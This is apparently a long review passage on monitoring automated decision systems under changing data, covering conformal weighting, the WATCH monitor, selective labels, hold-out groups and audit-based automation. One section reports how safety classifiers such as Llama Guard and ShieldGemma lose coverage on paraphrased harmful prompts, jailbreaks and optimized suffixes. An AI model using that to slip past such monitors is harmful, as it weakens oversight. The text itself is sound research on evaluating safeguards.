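A low escalation rate can mean that a system is deciding cases it should escalate. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, simulated an automated credit pipeline in which data providers sometimes failed to respond. In 15.6% of cases the evidence was incomplete and the pipeline should have escalated, but it decided 55% of those cases anyway. A simulated checking step cut that share to 6.5%. Sending the cases it caught to people would be an improvement, even though it would raise the escalation rate by about 7.6 percentage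 points, slightly more than the rise in the screening example.

### When errors rise and the rate stays flat

Suppose the share of positives in the screening example stays at 5%, but the system gets worse at telling positives from negatives. It now escalates only half of the positives and 11.6% of the negatives, which produces 25 correct escalations and 110 false alarms a day. The total is still 135, so the escalation rate stays at 13.5%, even though missed positives have risen from 10 to 25 a day. The yield has dropped from 29.6% to 18.5%, so an operator who tracks it would discover the problem.

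Sometimes the yield doesn't show that the system is failing either. Suppose fraudsters invent a method that the system never escalates and use it 30 times a day, in place of 30 ordinary payments. The system still catches 40 cases of the old kind of fraud a day, and false alarms fall from 95 to 92. The escalation rate (13.2%) and the yield (30.3%) barely change, but missed fraud rises from 10 to 40 cases a day. The escalated cases look normal because the system clears all of the new fraud.

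### A trigger based on false positives

Akhtyamov also tested a trigger based on the yield instead of the escalation rate. The simulated pipeline screened people and companies for compliance risks. Partway through, the regulator began interpreting the rules more narrowly, so the old screen flagged too many cases. Analysts reviewed every flag but audited only 5% of cleared cases. In one version, the pipeline started searching for a replacement rule when the share of false positives among reviewed flags was at least 5 percentage points above its old level for two consecutive windows of 500 cases.

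This trigger would not fire when positives tripled in the screening example, because the share of false positives among flags would fall from 70% to 41%. It would also fire by chance every two or three weeks in that example, because a window of 500 cases contains only about 68 escalations. In Akhtyamov's simulation, flags were much more common and very few were false at first, so a rise of 5 points was a clear signal. When the available replacement rules could correct for the change, the false positive rate in the medium-sized version of the test fell from 27.4% to 2.0% by the end, and the pipeline still missed only 1.9% of the cases it should have flagged.

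The repair can go badly wrong if the operator judges it by the same signal. Another version of the pipeline accepted any change that reduced the errors analysts could see. In one set of runs, it also lowered the false positive rate to 2.0%, but it did so by no longer flagging most risky cases, missing 79.7% of them on average. Across all the tests, it ended up missing more than 10% of risky cases in 49 of 90 runs. Akhtyamov prevented this by testing each change on old cases relabeled under the new rules, which requires someone to write those rules down correctly.

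Auditing cleared cases can reveal such misses directly, but a small audit takes time to show a change. In the example of the new fraud method, a 5% audit would check about 43 cleared cases a day and find 2 frauds on average, compared with one every two days before. The increase would be hard to see on the first day but obvious after a week, when the operator would expect to have found about 14 frauds instead of 3 or 4.

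## Can the reference population be estimated well enough?

Audits of current cases are small, so an operator who wants precise thresholds has to rely on a larger set of older labelled cases. Because the population has since changed, the operator has to estimate how the older cases differ from current ones, and that estimate can be wrong even with plenty of data.

### Weighting past cases by their features

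If only the features of cases have changed (covariate shift), an operator can make old cases represent the current population by giving each one the weight

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where p(x) is how common cases with features x were in the old population and q(x) is how common they are now. Re-weighting for label shift needs one ratio for each outcome. Here the operator needs one for every combination of features.

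Suppose a screening service has 1,000 labelled mammograms, 900 from an old scanner model and 100 from a new one, and half of its current images come from the new model. An old-model image then gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and a new-model image gets 0.5/0.1, or 5.

Nobody can count cases this way when there are dozens of features. The usual method is to train a classifier to tell old cases from current ones, using their features but not their labels, and then use its odds that a case is current as the weight. If the service trained one on the 1,000 old images and 1,000 current ones, it should give a new-model image an 83% chance of being current. The odds are 0.83/0.17, or about 5, which matches the weight above.

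Weighting has a cost, because a few heavily weighted cases now determine much of the result. A common measure of that cost is

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

In the example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 2,778, so the effective sample size is 360. The 1,000 weighted images are about as informative as 360 images drawn from the current population.

### Prediction sets with weighted cases

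*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) uses these weights to correct conformal prediction sets. A set that should contain the true outcome 90% of the time includes every outcome whose error would be within the 90th percentile of past errors. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 images have errors above that percentile, made up of 8% of the old-model images and 28% of the new-model images. With the current mix of scanners, the sets would miss 18% of outcomes instead of 10%.

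The weighted method gives each past error this share of the total:

w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

where x is the new case. The 100 large errors now carry 18% of the weight, so the method raises the cutoff until only 10% of the weight lies above it. The new case's own share counts as an infinitely large error, because nobody knows its true error yet. If that share exceeds 10%, the set includes every possible outcome.

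Tibshirani and colleagues prove that these sets contain the true outcome at least 90% of the time if the weights are right and only the distribution of features has changed. Multiplying all the weights by the same constant makes no difference because the constant cancels. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also explains the method, using an example of two groups whose shares change.

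In a test on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by NASA airfoils, ordinary 90% prediction sets covered only 82.2% of shifted cases, averaged over 5,000 random splits of the data. The true weights raised coverage to 90.8%, and weights estimated by a classifier raised it to 91.0%. Coverage varied more between splits than it did without a shift, entirely because the effective sample size was smaller.

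The conditions were favourable, with only five features and a shift that the researchers had created by resampling on two of them, in exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. The second classifier they tried, a random forest, gave about 2% of cases a 100% probability of being new. That implies an infinite weight, so they capped its probabilities at 99%.

They note that weights are hard to estimate when cases have many features, and suggest using only the variable behind the change, if there is one. For example, if two hospitals differ only in their shares of men and women, the operator can calculate the weights from those shares and ignore hundreds of other measurements. The scanner example works the same way. But the operator has to know what changed, and that the cases within each group look as they did before.

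### When a few cases carry much of the weight

Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, considers a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the old data and 1% of current cases. Each old case from the subgroup has a weight of about 21. If the operator has 10,000 labelled cases, five of them represent the whole subgroup.

Earlier guarantees depended on the largest weight and were as weak as if the sample were 21 times smaller. Pournaderi proves a guarantee for which that factor is only about 5, because the subgroup is 1% of current cases and the operator has accepted a miss rate of 5%. Such guarantees can improve only so far, because for any shift, some distributions of errors make a loss of precision unavoidable wherever the operator sets the cutoff. The size of that loss depends on the average squared weight, which also determines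 the effective sample size.

Even a valid guarantee may be weaker than an operator expects. The 90% is an average over all the labelled samples the operator might have drawn. About half of those samples produce sets that fall short of the target, even without a shift. Pournaderi gives a formula for raising the target enough to make a shortfall unlikely.

All this assumes the operator knows the weights. If the operator has to estimate them, coverage can fall by up to half the average error in the estimates, according to a bound by Lei and Candès that Pournaderi cites. If the estimates are off by 0.2 on average, coverage could therefore fall by up to 10 percentage points.

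Wang and Goel (2026) show in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* that estimated weights can be far too high where the old data contain few or no cases. They cap the weights while estimating them, then raise the coverage target to compensate. True weights average 1 over the old population, so the average of the capped weights falls below 1 by the amount the cap removes. In the scanner example, a cap of 4.5 lowers the average to 0.95, and the operator would raise the target from 90% to 95%. A cap of 3 lowers it to 0.8, which would require an impossible target of 110%.

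For Pournaderi's subgroup, a cap of 1 removes only about 1 percentage point, so an operator could almost ignore the weights and aim for 96% instead of 95%. Precise weights matter most when much of the population has changed, as with the scanners.

### When old and new cases barely overlap

A classifier can estimate the ratio of new to old cases only where both occur. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) gives an example with two round clouds of points whose centres are about four standard deviations apart. In a finite sample, a straight line may separate the two clouds perfectly. Logistic regression can then push its predicted probabilities ever closer to 0 and 1, and the estimated ratios become extremely inaccurate even though the true ratios are finite.

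More data may not help much. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) describes a simple one-dimensional example in which exponentially larger samples reduced the error only linearly. Newer estimators are more accurate when the two distributions are far apart, at least on artificial data. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) reports tests on pairs of bell-shaped distributions with 40 to 160 dimensions. In one case, its method had a mean squared error of 0.72, compared with 500 for an older method.

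Leong encountered the problem when testing whether weighted prediction sets could restore coverage after an alarm, using the four safety classifiers described earlier. The reference was 300 harmless prompts with known labels. Leong trained a logistic regression to distinguish their embeddings from those of the new prompts, and used its odds, limited to between 0.1 and 10, as the weights. The table shows how often the 90% sets contained the true label when the new prompts were paraphrases of harmful ones.

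| Classifier | Before the shift | After, unweighted | After, weighted | Effective sample size (out of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% | 46 |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% | 300 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% | 300 |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% | 300 |

For the last three classifiers, the regression separated old prompts from new ones perfectly. It gave each old prompt almost no chance of being new, so every weight fell to the minimum of 0.1. Equal weights don't change the percentile, so the correction stopped working without any error message. The effective sample size was also misleading, because operators usually worry when it is low, and equal weights put it at its maximum. The same failure occurred for these classifiers when the new prompts were real jailbreaks or had optimized suffixes.

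Wang and Goel's check would have caught this. The weights averaged 0.1 instead of 1, which implies raising the coverage target by 90 points.

A shortcut in the method also helped hide the failure. Leong gave each new prompt a fixed weight of 1, whereas Tibshirani and colleagues use the new case's own ratio. With the same limits, that ratio would have been 10. The 300 old prompts had a combined weight of 30, so the new prompt would have had a quarter of the total weight, and every set would have included both labels. The system would then have referred every prompt to a reviewer, and the operator would have noticed quickly.

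### Fewer dimensions, better weights

The embeddings have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions. In 768 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any 500 points into any two groups, whether or not the groups differ systematically. To test this explanation, Leong randomly divided harmless prompts into groups of 300 and 200. With Text-Moderation's embeddings, the regression correctly classified 94% of the prompts it had trained on, but its AUC on other prompts was 0.53, barely better than chance. About 30% of the weights fell to the minimum even though there was no shift.

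An operator should therefore test the classifier on cases it did not train on. If it does no better than chance on them, the apparent separation is noise. If it still separates old and new cases perfectly, the two populations barely overlap, and only labels from the new population can help. The number of dimensions does not fully explain the collapse, because DeBERTa's embeddings also have 768 dimensions and its weights did not collapse in this test.

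Leong then reduced the embeddings to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. On the real jailbreaks, which the paper calls temporal shift, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again with 64 dimensions, and both classifiers' weights collapsed with 128. Leong did not measure the gain in coverage for the other shifts.

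The improved coverage for Llama Guard is based on an effective sample size of about 20. At that size, coverage would typically be off by around 7 points in either direction.

The experiment is better evidence for the collapse than for the remedy. As in Leong's monitoring tests, the outcomes changed along with the features, and feature weights are not designed to correct for that. Leong also did not measure how many sets contained both labels. Such a set always contains the correct label but leaves the decision to a reviewer, so part of the improvement may come from more cases being escalated.

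### Frozen and moving references

Monitoring has a related problem. An operator has to choose which past cases count as normal, and whether that choice should ever change.

Suppose the escalation rate in the screening example rises by 0.25 percentage points a week, from 13.5% to 20.5% over 28 weeks. An operator who compares each week with the previous four sees an average gap of about 0.6 points. With 7,000 cases a week, the standard error of that gap is about 0.5 points, so no single week looks unusual. If a growing share of positives causes the rise, missed positives triple from 10 to 30 a day without an alarm. If the operator instead compared each week with a fixed reference from the start, the gap would reach three standard errors after about six weeks and 7 points after 28 weeks.

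Adding up the weekly gaps, as CUSUM does, would make a moving reference more sensitive to slow drift, because the gap would be positive in about nine weeks out of ten. But if the rate jumps by 7 points overnight and stays there, the gap from a moving reference disappears after four weeks, whether or not anyone has dealt with the cause.

A frozen reference has the opposite weakness of repeatedly raising alarms about normal changes. A clinic that froze its reference in August would get an alarm every winter. A frozen reference can also raise false alarms from the start if its cases are less varied than real traffic. Leong calibrated a monitor for DeBERTa on harmless prompts from a single dataset, then ran it on 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including computer code, creative writing and long conversations. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the threshold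 on the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%.

Creative writing prompts caused most of the false alarms. DeBERTa scored 62% of the creative prompts as unsafe, and Leong removed those before the test, but the remaining ones still had scores unusual enough to trigger the monitor. An operator who could not remove such prompts might see even more false alarms.

The size of a frozen reference also matters. In another of Leong's tests, paraphrased harmful prompts gradually entered the stream until they made up 30% of it. A monitor with 100 reference scores detected 4 of 10 such shifts, while one with 500 detected all 10. For a betting test with a nominal 5% false alarm rate, simulated false alarm rates were at most 0.8% when the true average score was known, between 1% and 4.5% when the test estimated that average from 500 scores, and between 0.2% and 2.2% when it used 2,000.

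Leong froze the reference in these experiments but recommends a moving one for long deployments. An operator can also run both, using the frozen reference to catch slow drift and the moving one to catch sudden changes. Separate frozen references work better than one when the calendar explains much of the variation. The Belgian card payments described earlier, for instance, fell into four types of day, so a bank could compare Sundays with past Sundays. Replacing a frozen reference should be a deliberate decision, because replacing it after every alarm turns it into a moving reference.

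None of this makes a reference correct. An outdated confusion matrix stays wrong no matter how many old cases it includes. BOT-Orch had a perfect reference only because its researchers knew the true diagnoses.

### Re-weight first, then raise an alarm

WATCH, the monitoring system of Prinster and colleagues, is the most promising response to these problems. It corrects for mild changes in features by re-weighting the data and raises an alarm only when re-weighting cannot account for the new data. The researchers' example is a model that predicts sepsis from a patient's age. If more young adults arrive, the model needs no repair, because the old data contain many of them and their risk is easy to predict. The system should alert the operator if the new patients are much older than any in the old data, or if a new microbe is unusually dangerous to children.

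WATCH runs two conformal test martingales, the betting method explained earlier. One gambler bets on the features alone, using each case's distance to its nearest neighbour. The other bets on the model's prediction errors. At first, both treat all past cases equally. When the first gambler's wealth passes a set level, WATCH freezes the reference cases and trains a classifier to distinguish them from new ones. It updates this classifier after every case and uses its odds as weights. The second gambler then bets on weighted p-values:

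p = weight of cases with larger errors + u × weight of cases with equal errors

where the weights of the reference cases and the new case add up to 1, and u is again a random number between 0 and 1.

In the scanner example, 18% of current images have errors above the old 90th percentile. Without weights, these images all get p-values below about 0.1, so small p-values are too common and the gambler makes money. With the right weights, an error at the old 90th percentile has a p-value of 0.18. Since 18% of images have p-values that low, the gambler no longer has an advantage.

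The combination of the two results also suggests a cause.

| Features gambler | Errors gambler | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | Does not win | A mild feature shift that the weights explain |
| Wins | Wins | A feature shift too extreme to correct |
| Does not win | Wins | A concept shift |

This diagnosis is only a starting point because it can miss a cause. If a new microbe arrives together with older patients, both gamblers win, and the diagnosis in the table is a change in the patients' ages alone.

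WATCH, too, could miss perfect separation, where old and new cases do not overlap. The new case then has nearly all the weight, so its p-value is almost entirely random and there is nothing to bet on. Prinster and colleagues therefore leave out the random part whenever the prediction set includes every possible outcome. This makes the p-value close to 0, and a series of such cases sets off the alarm.

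### How well WATCH works

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on US data about medical spending, with a mild feature shift after the first 500 of 3,000 cases. The shift made the predictions easier, so the coverage of unweighted prediction intervals rose above its 90% target. An ordinary martingale still raised an alarm. WATCH narrowed the intervals, kept coverage on target and raised no alarm. These results are averages over 200 runs, and results on two other datasets were similar.

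In a test on small photographs, the researchers brightened some of the images. WATCH raised no alarm at the two milder levels of brightening, but it did when 70% of the images had the strongest change. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm even at the mildest level.

The next table shows how many cases each method needed to detect a concept shift. The risk test is the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas described earlier. The restarting versions of both methods allow occasional false alarms.

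| Data | WATCH | Risk test | WATCH, restarting | Risk test, restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was three to five times as fast as the basic risk test, but the restarting versions came much closer to its speed. Ordinary martingales were about as fast as WATCH here, so re-weighting was not the reason for its speed, but WATCH raises fewer unnecessary alarms than they do. In a separate timing test, computation took less than a second per run for WATCH and 82 to 216 seconds for the restarting risk test.

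An alarm from WATCH can usefully warn the operator that the weights are unreliable, even when errors have not increased. In one simulation, logistic regression estimated the weights but could not represent how the old and new cases differed. The weights were wrong, the prediction intervals became too wide, and WATCH raised an alarm although coverage had gone up. When a neural network estimated the weights instead, WATCH adapted without an alarm.

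The limit on false alarms is also less certain than for ordinary martingales, because it assumes that the estimated weights are correct. A later revision of the paper added a condition missing from the main theorem, that the order of past cases must not help to predict the next one. Independent cases satisfy this condition. WATCH also reuses its reference cases after it starts re-weighting, which weakens the guarantee, as it does for ordinary martingales with a fixed reference. The guarantee would hold exactly only with fresh reference cases for each new case, or with a reference so large that it has no sampling error.

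The biggest practical limitation is that the errors gambler needs the true label of every case it bets on. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) offers a test of the covariate-shift assumption for two samples instead of a stream, but any such test requires outcomes because the assumption is about them. WATCH can start re-weighting as soon as the features change, but the operator can't tell whether the new weights are helping until labels arrive.

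WATCH needed between 116 and 190 labelled cases in the concept-shift tests. Reviewers who audit 20 random cases a day and can label each one correctly straight away would collect that many in 6 to 10 days, but a lender would have to wait at least a year.

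## Can past labels show that today's automated decisions are safe?

Most methods for checking an automated system rely on labels being correct and representative once they arrive. In practice, labels arrive late and exist mainly for cases that someone reviewed or accepted. The system's decisions can also change the outcomes that the labels record. For example, a patient it flags may get treatment and never fall ill.

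### Missing and altered outcomes

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains selective labels using bail decisions. Courts use risk scores to predict whether a defendant will miss trial or commit another crime if released. Nobody can observe that outcome for defendants who stay in jail, so the labels describe only people whom earlier decisions released. In the screening example, an operator who learned outcomes only from escalated cases would think that 29.6% of all cases were positive, when the true rate is 5%.

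Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining on labels from accepted cases alone can move a model as far from the right one as the model's settings allow. In their example, every loan applicant would repay. One group makes up 90% of applicants, and the model can't score that group higher than the other. With all the labels, it would score both groups equally, and the lender would accept everyone. But once the model scores the smaller group even slightly higher, the lender accepts only that group and sees only its repayments. Retraining then pushes the two scores as far apart as possible.

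Valdrighi and colleagues propose estimating a range for each rejected applicant's chance of repayment and training the model against the worst case in that range. They calculate the range from accepted applicants with similar features, using a constant that limits how quickly the chance of repayment can change as the features change. In a lending simulation, the average range narrowed to about 8 percentage points, and the resulting model was closer to one trained on all the labels than the models from any other method they tried. But a lender with a fixed cutoff can't learn the constant from accepted applicants alone. The researchers assumed a known value in their main experiments and estimated it in another by accepting a few applicants at random.

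A different error arises when decisions based on a model's predictions change the outcomes, which researchers call performativity. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of a disease, and doctors treat 80 of them with a drug that halves the risk. Only 24 fall ill instead of 40, so the model seems to overestimate risk. If the operator recalibrates it to match, similar patients will get a score of 24%, doctors will treat fewer of them, and more will fall ill. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, describe this danger for QRISK3, a model of cardiovascular risk whose high scores can lead doctors to prescribe statins.

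### When treatment hides a model's decline

Monitoring only untreated patients, whose outcomes the model has not altered, can fail, as Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*. Doctors mostly treat patients with high scores, so the patients left to monitor mostly have low scores.

Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as high risk. Without treatment, 60% of the flagged patients and 5% of the others would fall ill. Doctors treat 90 of the flagged patients and none of the others. Then the population changes, and only 30% of flagged patients would fall ill without treatment. The table shows the model's error rate. An error is a flagged patient who would have stayed well without treatment, or an unflagged patient who falls ill.

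| | All patients, if nobody had treatment | Untreated patients | Untreated patients, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 8.5% | 5.4% | 8.5% |
| After the change | 11.5% | 5.7% | 11.5% |

The error rate among untreated patients rises by only a ninth as much as the true rate, so a monitor would need far more patients to detect the change. A monitor can also raise false alarms. In one simulation by Feng and colleagues, a monitor of the raw error rate raised far too many after clinicians began to follow the model more closely.

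The last column uses inverse-propensity weighting, which divides each patient's contribution by the probability of the treatment that patient received. A flagged patient had a 10% chance of going untreated, so each of the 10 untreated flagged patients counts ten times. On average, this gives the error rate the whole population would have had without treatment.

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, which shares several authors with the first study, compares ways to monitor a simulated model that predicts hospital readmission. Clinicians could send patients home with or without a follow-up appointment. The unadjusted monitor's detection speed varied widely across 12 kinds of sudden change. It was the fastest when the change affected everyone, partly because clinicians' response to the model had already lowered the measured yield. In some other settings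 it was among the slowest.

Weighting works only if every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment and the records include everything that affects both the treatment and the outcome. The operator can't verify the second condition. The operator also has to spend some time after deployment just learning how clinicians choose treatments.

The first condition tends to fail when clinicians trust the model. If they treat 99 of 100 flagged patients, the one untreated patient has to represent all 100. In the high-trust simulation by Feng and colleagues, the weighted monitor never detected the model's decline, even though it had the exact treatment probabilities.

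Feng and colleagues therefore compare patients who have similar scores. Their monitor checks whether untreated patients with a given score, such as 60%, still fall ill as often as before. A change in how many high-scoring patients go untreated doesn't distort this comparison, and the monitor needs no weights. But it assumes that among patients with the same score, treatment decisions are unrelated to risk, or that any resulting bias stays constant. The monitor detected more declines than the alternatives when trust was low or moderate, and about as many as a Bayesian method when trust was high. Greater trust still delayed detection when the decline affected mainly high-risk patients.

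The monitoring method was also applied to a model that predicts nausea after surgery, using hospital records. Monitoring began in December 2019 and raised an alarm in late 2020. The cause is uncertain because the hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs and the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery.

Randomizing treatment gives the operator exact weights, but it doesn't always speed up detection. In the readmission simulation, it sped up detection when the change affected patients who had follow-up appointments, but slowed it when the change affected patients without them. This was because clinicians sent more patients home without follow-up when treatment wasn't randomized.

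An operator may not know whether a model affects outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) offers a test that intervenes on a set number of cases and gives a yes-or-no answer. The effect may change over time, so the operator can repeat the test.

### Hold-out groups and their ethical cost

Chislett and colleagues argue that hospitals may need a hold-out group of patients whose doctors do not see the model's scores. These patients can still receive any treatment available to others. Their outcomes show the risk under ordinary care, so the hospital can use them to check or retrain the model. The researchers doubt that statistical corrections can replace such a group in Britain, because health records rarely show which treatments a score prompted.

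The ethical objection to a hold-out group is that a hospital may harm patients by withholding a useful score. Clinical trials usually rely on equipoise, meaning real uncertainty about which treatment is better. Chislett and colleagues acknowledge that a hold-out group usually lacks this defence. If the score is known to help, there is no uncertainty, and if it doesn't, the hospital has no reason to use it.

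Asking for consent reduces this problem, but volunteers differ from other patients, so a model trained on them may be inaccurate for everyone else. A hospital system could instead hold out whole hospitals or regions chosen at random. Patients in the same place would then get the same care, but their care would depend on where they live.

Chislett and colleagues contrast two models. SPARRA predicts the risk that a patient in Scotland will have an emergency hospital admission within a year. Family doctors see the scores monthly and consider many other things, so withholding some scores would probably do little immediate harm. The Epic sepsis model updates its score every 15 minutes, and a quick response can save a life. The researchers say that withholding these scores for a hold-out group would grossly violate research ethics, even with consent.

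The method is therefore least usable where hospitals most need accurate scores. The alternatives also raise ethical problems, because a model can get worse for every patient if nobody updates it or if a hospital updates it using altered outcomes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes monitors that use the altered data directly, including one that tries to distinguish drift caused by the model from drift with other causes.

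Outside medicine, the cost may be mainly financial. A lender can approve a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally reject and accept the extra defaults.

### Why past labels cannot guarantee current safety

Even perfectly representative labels describe past cases. Deng proves that, without an assumption about how outcomes change, these labels can't guarantee anything about the risk of current automated decisions.

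In the proof, an operator knows the features and score of every case so far, which cases analysts audited, and every label that has arrived. Based on this information, the system automatically approves some current payments whose labels have not arrived. These payments could all be legitimate or all be fraudulent. The operator would have observed the same things either way, so the system would make the same decisions. Its current risk would be 0% if the payments were all legitimate and 100% if they were all fraudulent. Any guarantee that the risk is below, say, 2% would therefore be false if they were all fraudulent.

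This rules out a guarantee based only on old labels and current scores, no matter how much data the operator has or how good the model is. The sequential risk tests described earlier don't provide such a guarantee, because they measure risk on cases whose labels have arrived. The method of Gibbs and Candès doesn't either, because its guarantee covers only a long-run average.

The proof shows that an operator who trusts past labels is relying on a limit to how fast things change, and that the data can't establish this limit. Some limit is plausible, since nobody expects every payment to turn fraudulent overnight, and the proof doesn't show that past labels are useless or that automation is unsafe.

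The proof also leaves room for guarantees that assume a particular kind of shift. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, estimate a model's risk in a new hospital that has no labels, using an old hospital where doctors ordered the relevant test for only some patients. Their starting point is

risk in new hospital = average over old patients of (q(x)/p(x)) × (D/π(x)) × loss

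Here q(x)/p(x) is the ratio used earlier to re-weight cases by their features, D is 1 if the patient had the test and 0 otherwise, and π(x) is the chance that a patient with features x had it. Suppose patients of a certain kind are twice as common in the new hospital and had a 25% chance of being tested. Each of them who was tested counts eight times. Ulichney and Coston combine these weights with a model of the expected loss, which makes the estimate less sensitive to errors in either the weights or the model.

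Using past test results from one hospital to judge automated decisions at another requires four assumptions. Among patients with the same features, the choice to test must be unrelated to the outcome. Patients with the same features must have the same risk at both hospitals. Every kind of patient must have some chance of being tested, and the old data must cover the kinds of patient seen at the new hospital.

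On intensive-care records with simulated outcomes, the method had less bias than the alternatives at all three hospitals whose patients differed from the original ones. With real test results, the true risk was unknown, so the estimates could not be compared against it. The first two assumptions cannot be tested with such data, and breaking either one in simulations made the estimates increasingly biased.

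### Automating only what recent audits support

Deng's remedy is to have the operator state the assumption about change as a number chosen in advance. Before using the system, the operator fixes the model, a limit on the error rate for each automatic action, and up to 40 candidate thresholds per action. Each threshold defines a region, such as all payments with scores below 0.04. The operator then does the following in every period.

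1. Choose cases for audit at random, giving each the same chance whatever its score.
2. Use only the audit labels that have arrived by now.
3. For each region, count the audits and errors in a window of past periods and calculate the average age of the labels.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the error rate in that window and add an allowance for the labels' age.
5. Authorize the region only if the total is within the limit, and use the largest authorized region for each action.
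6. If the approval and blocking regions overlap, keep automatic approval and turn off automatic blocking.
7. Send every remaining case to an analyst, and count audits of automated cases as part of the analysts' workload.

The test for each region is

U + L × average age of the labels ≤ error limit

where U is the upper bound and L is the largest rise in risk per period that the operator allows for. With k errors in n audits and r = k/n, U is the error rate above r that solves

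n × [r ln(r/U) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − U))] = ln(1/δ)

where δ is the accepted chance of a mistake, divided among all the thresholds and periods. If the current risk really is no higher than the average risk in the window plus the allowance, the chance of ever authorizing an unsafe region is at most the total δ.

Random audits address selective labeling, and the allowance addresses late labels. Neither corrects for altered outcomes, because the method assumes that an audit reveals whether the automatic decision was right.

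In one of Deng's examples, 6,643 audits of low-scoring online payments found 85 frauds, or 1.28%. The upper bound on the fraud rate was 1.906%, just under the 2% limit. With no allowance for the age of the audits, the system could automatically approve 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments. Analysts reviewed the other 490 and audited 308 of the approved ones, making 798 reviews in total.

### How far back to look

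A longer window contains more audits, which lowers the upper bound, but its labels are older. If labels arrive after d periods and the window covers W periods, the average label is about d + (W − 1)/2 periods old.

In the screening example, the system clears 865 cases a day, of which 10 are positive. Suppose the operator audits 10% of the cleared cases, gets labels after three days, and wants at most 2% of cleared cases to be positive. The allowance is 0.01 percentage points a day, and the table uses a 5% chance of error for a single check.

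| Window | Audits | Positives found | Upper bound | Allowance for age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 865 | 10 | 2.3% | 0.1 points | 2.4% |
| 40 days | 3,460 | 40 | 1.7% | 0.2 points | 1.9% |
| 160 days | 13,840 | 160 | 1.4% | 0.8 points | 2.2% |

Only the 40-day window supports automatic clearance. If labels took 30 days to arrive instead of three, even the best window would give a total of about 2.1%, and people would have to review everything. The operator has to choose the window before looking at the errors, because trying several and keeping the best would favour windows that had few errors by luck.

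Strict limits require many audits even if the system makes no errors. At the same 5% level, a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 audits without an error, or about 6,000 if the allowance for age uses up half the limit.

### How much automation the audits supported

Deng tested the method on online payments, card payments and Bitcoin transactions, with audit rates of 10%, 20% and 30% respectively. The limit on fraud among automatic approvals was 2% for the online payments and Bitcoin, and 0.1% for the card payments. Labels arrived three periods late, where a period was a day, an hour or a time step in the Bitcoin data. The table shows the share of cases the system could automate.

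| Allowance per period, as a share of the error limit | Online payments | Card payments | Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| 0.5% | 71.1% | 56.5% | 77.9% |
| 1% | 53.0% | 40.5% | 73.8% |
| 2.5% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% |
| 5% | 0% | 0.3% | 26.9% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first row is a best case because it assumes that current risk is no higher than the average in the audited window. Even then, analysts had to review 24.1%, 46.0% and 43.1% of cases, including audits. Error rates among automatic approvals averaged 1.38%, 0.013% and 1.93%, all within the limits. A small allowance for higher current risk removed most of the automation for the two kinds of payment.

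Auditing more cases can reduce the total amount of review. For the online payments, total review was 27.0% of cases at a 5% audit rate, 23.2% at 10%, 29.5% at 20% and 37.6% at 30%. At 5%, the system had too little evidence to automate as many cases as it did at 10%. Above 10%, the extra audits took more time than they saved. The best rate differed for the other datasets and depended on how late the labels were. For Bitcoin with a 20% audit rate, automation fell from 75.3% with immediate labels to 42.4% with labels seven periods late.

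The workload in some periods is also much higher than the average. In Deng's simulations of card payments, analysts had to review every case in at least 5% of periods, which could quickly create the kind of backlog described earlier.

The results show more clearly that the guarantee reduces automation than that it prevents harm. On the card payments, thresholds that Deng set once from earlier audits automated 88.6% of cases, compared with 67.4% for the new method, and both had error rates far below the limit. On the Bitcoin data, errors exceeded the limit in about a fifth of periods under either policy. Deng's guarantee covers the underlying error rate, not the number of errors in each batch. It also counts every fraud equally, whatever the amount. On the card payments, fraud made up about three times as large a share of the approved money as of the approved payments. Deng simulated the audits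 and label delays, so the study doesn't show how real analysts would cope.

### Setting the allowance

The method depends on L, and Deng found no reliable way to set it. In a separate stress test on a million synthetic bank-account applications, 99.2% of applications stayed automated with an allowance of 10% of the error limit per month. Deng had predicted that this allowance would stop all automation, and the prediction failed in all ten runs.

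The failure follows from the formula. The labels were only a month old, so the allowance used just 10% of the limit, and the audits had left far more than that unused. In the other datasets, the labels were many periods old, and the same setting used much more of the limit. An operator therefore can't copy a standard percentage from another system.

Past data did not provide a good value either. Deng used earlier audits to calculate how much the risk in each region might have risen from one period to the next. For automatic approvals, the median upper bound on this increase was 8 to 16 times the entire error limit, depending on the dataset. Risk had probably not risen that much, but the audits were too sparse to rule it out. Using these values would have stopped all automation.

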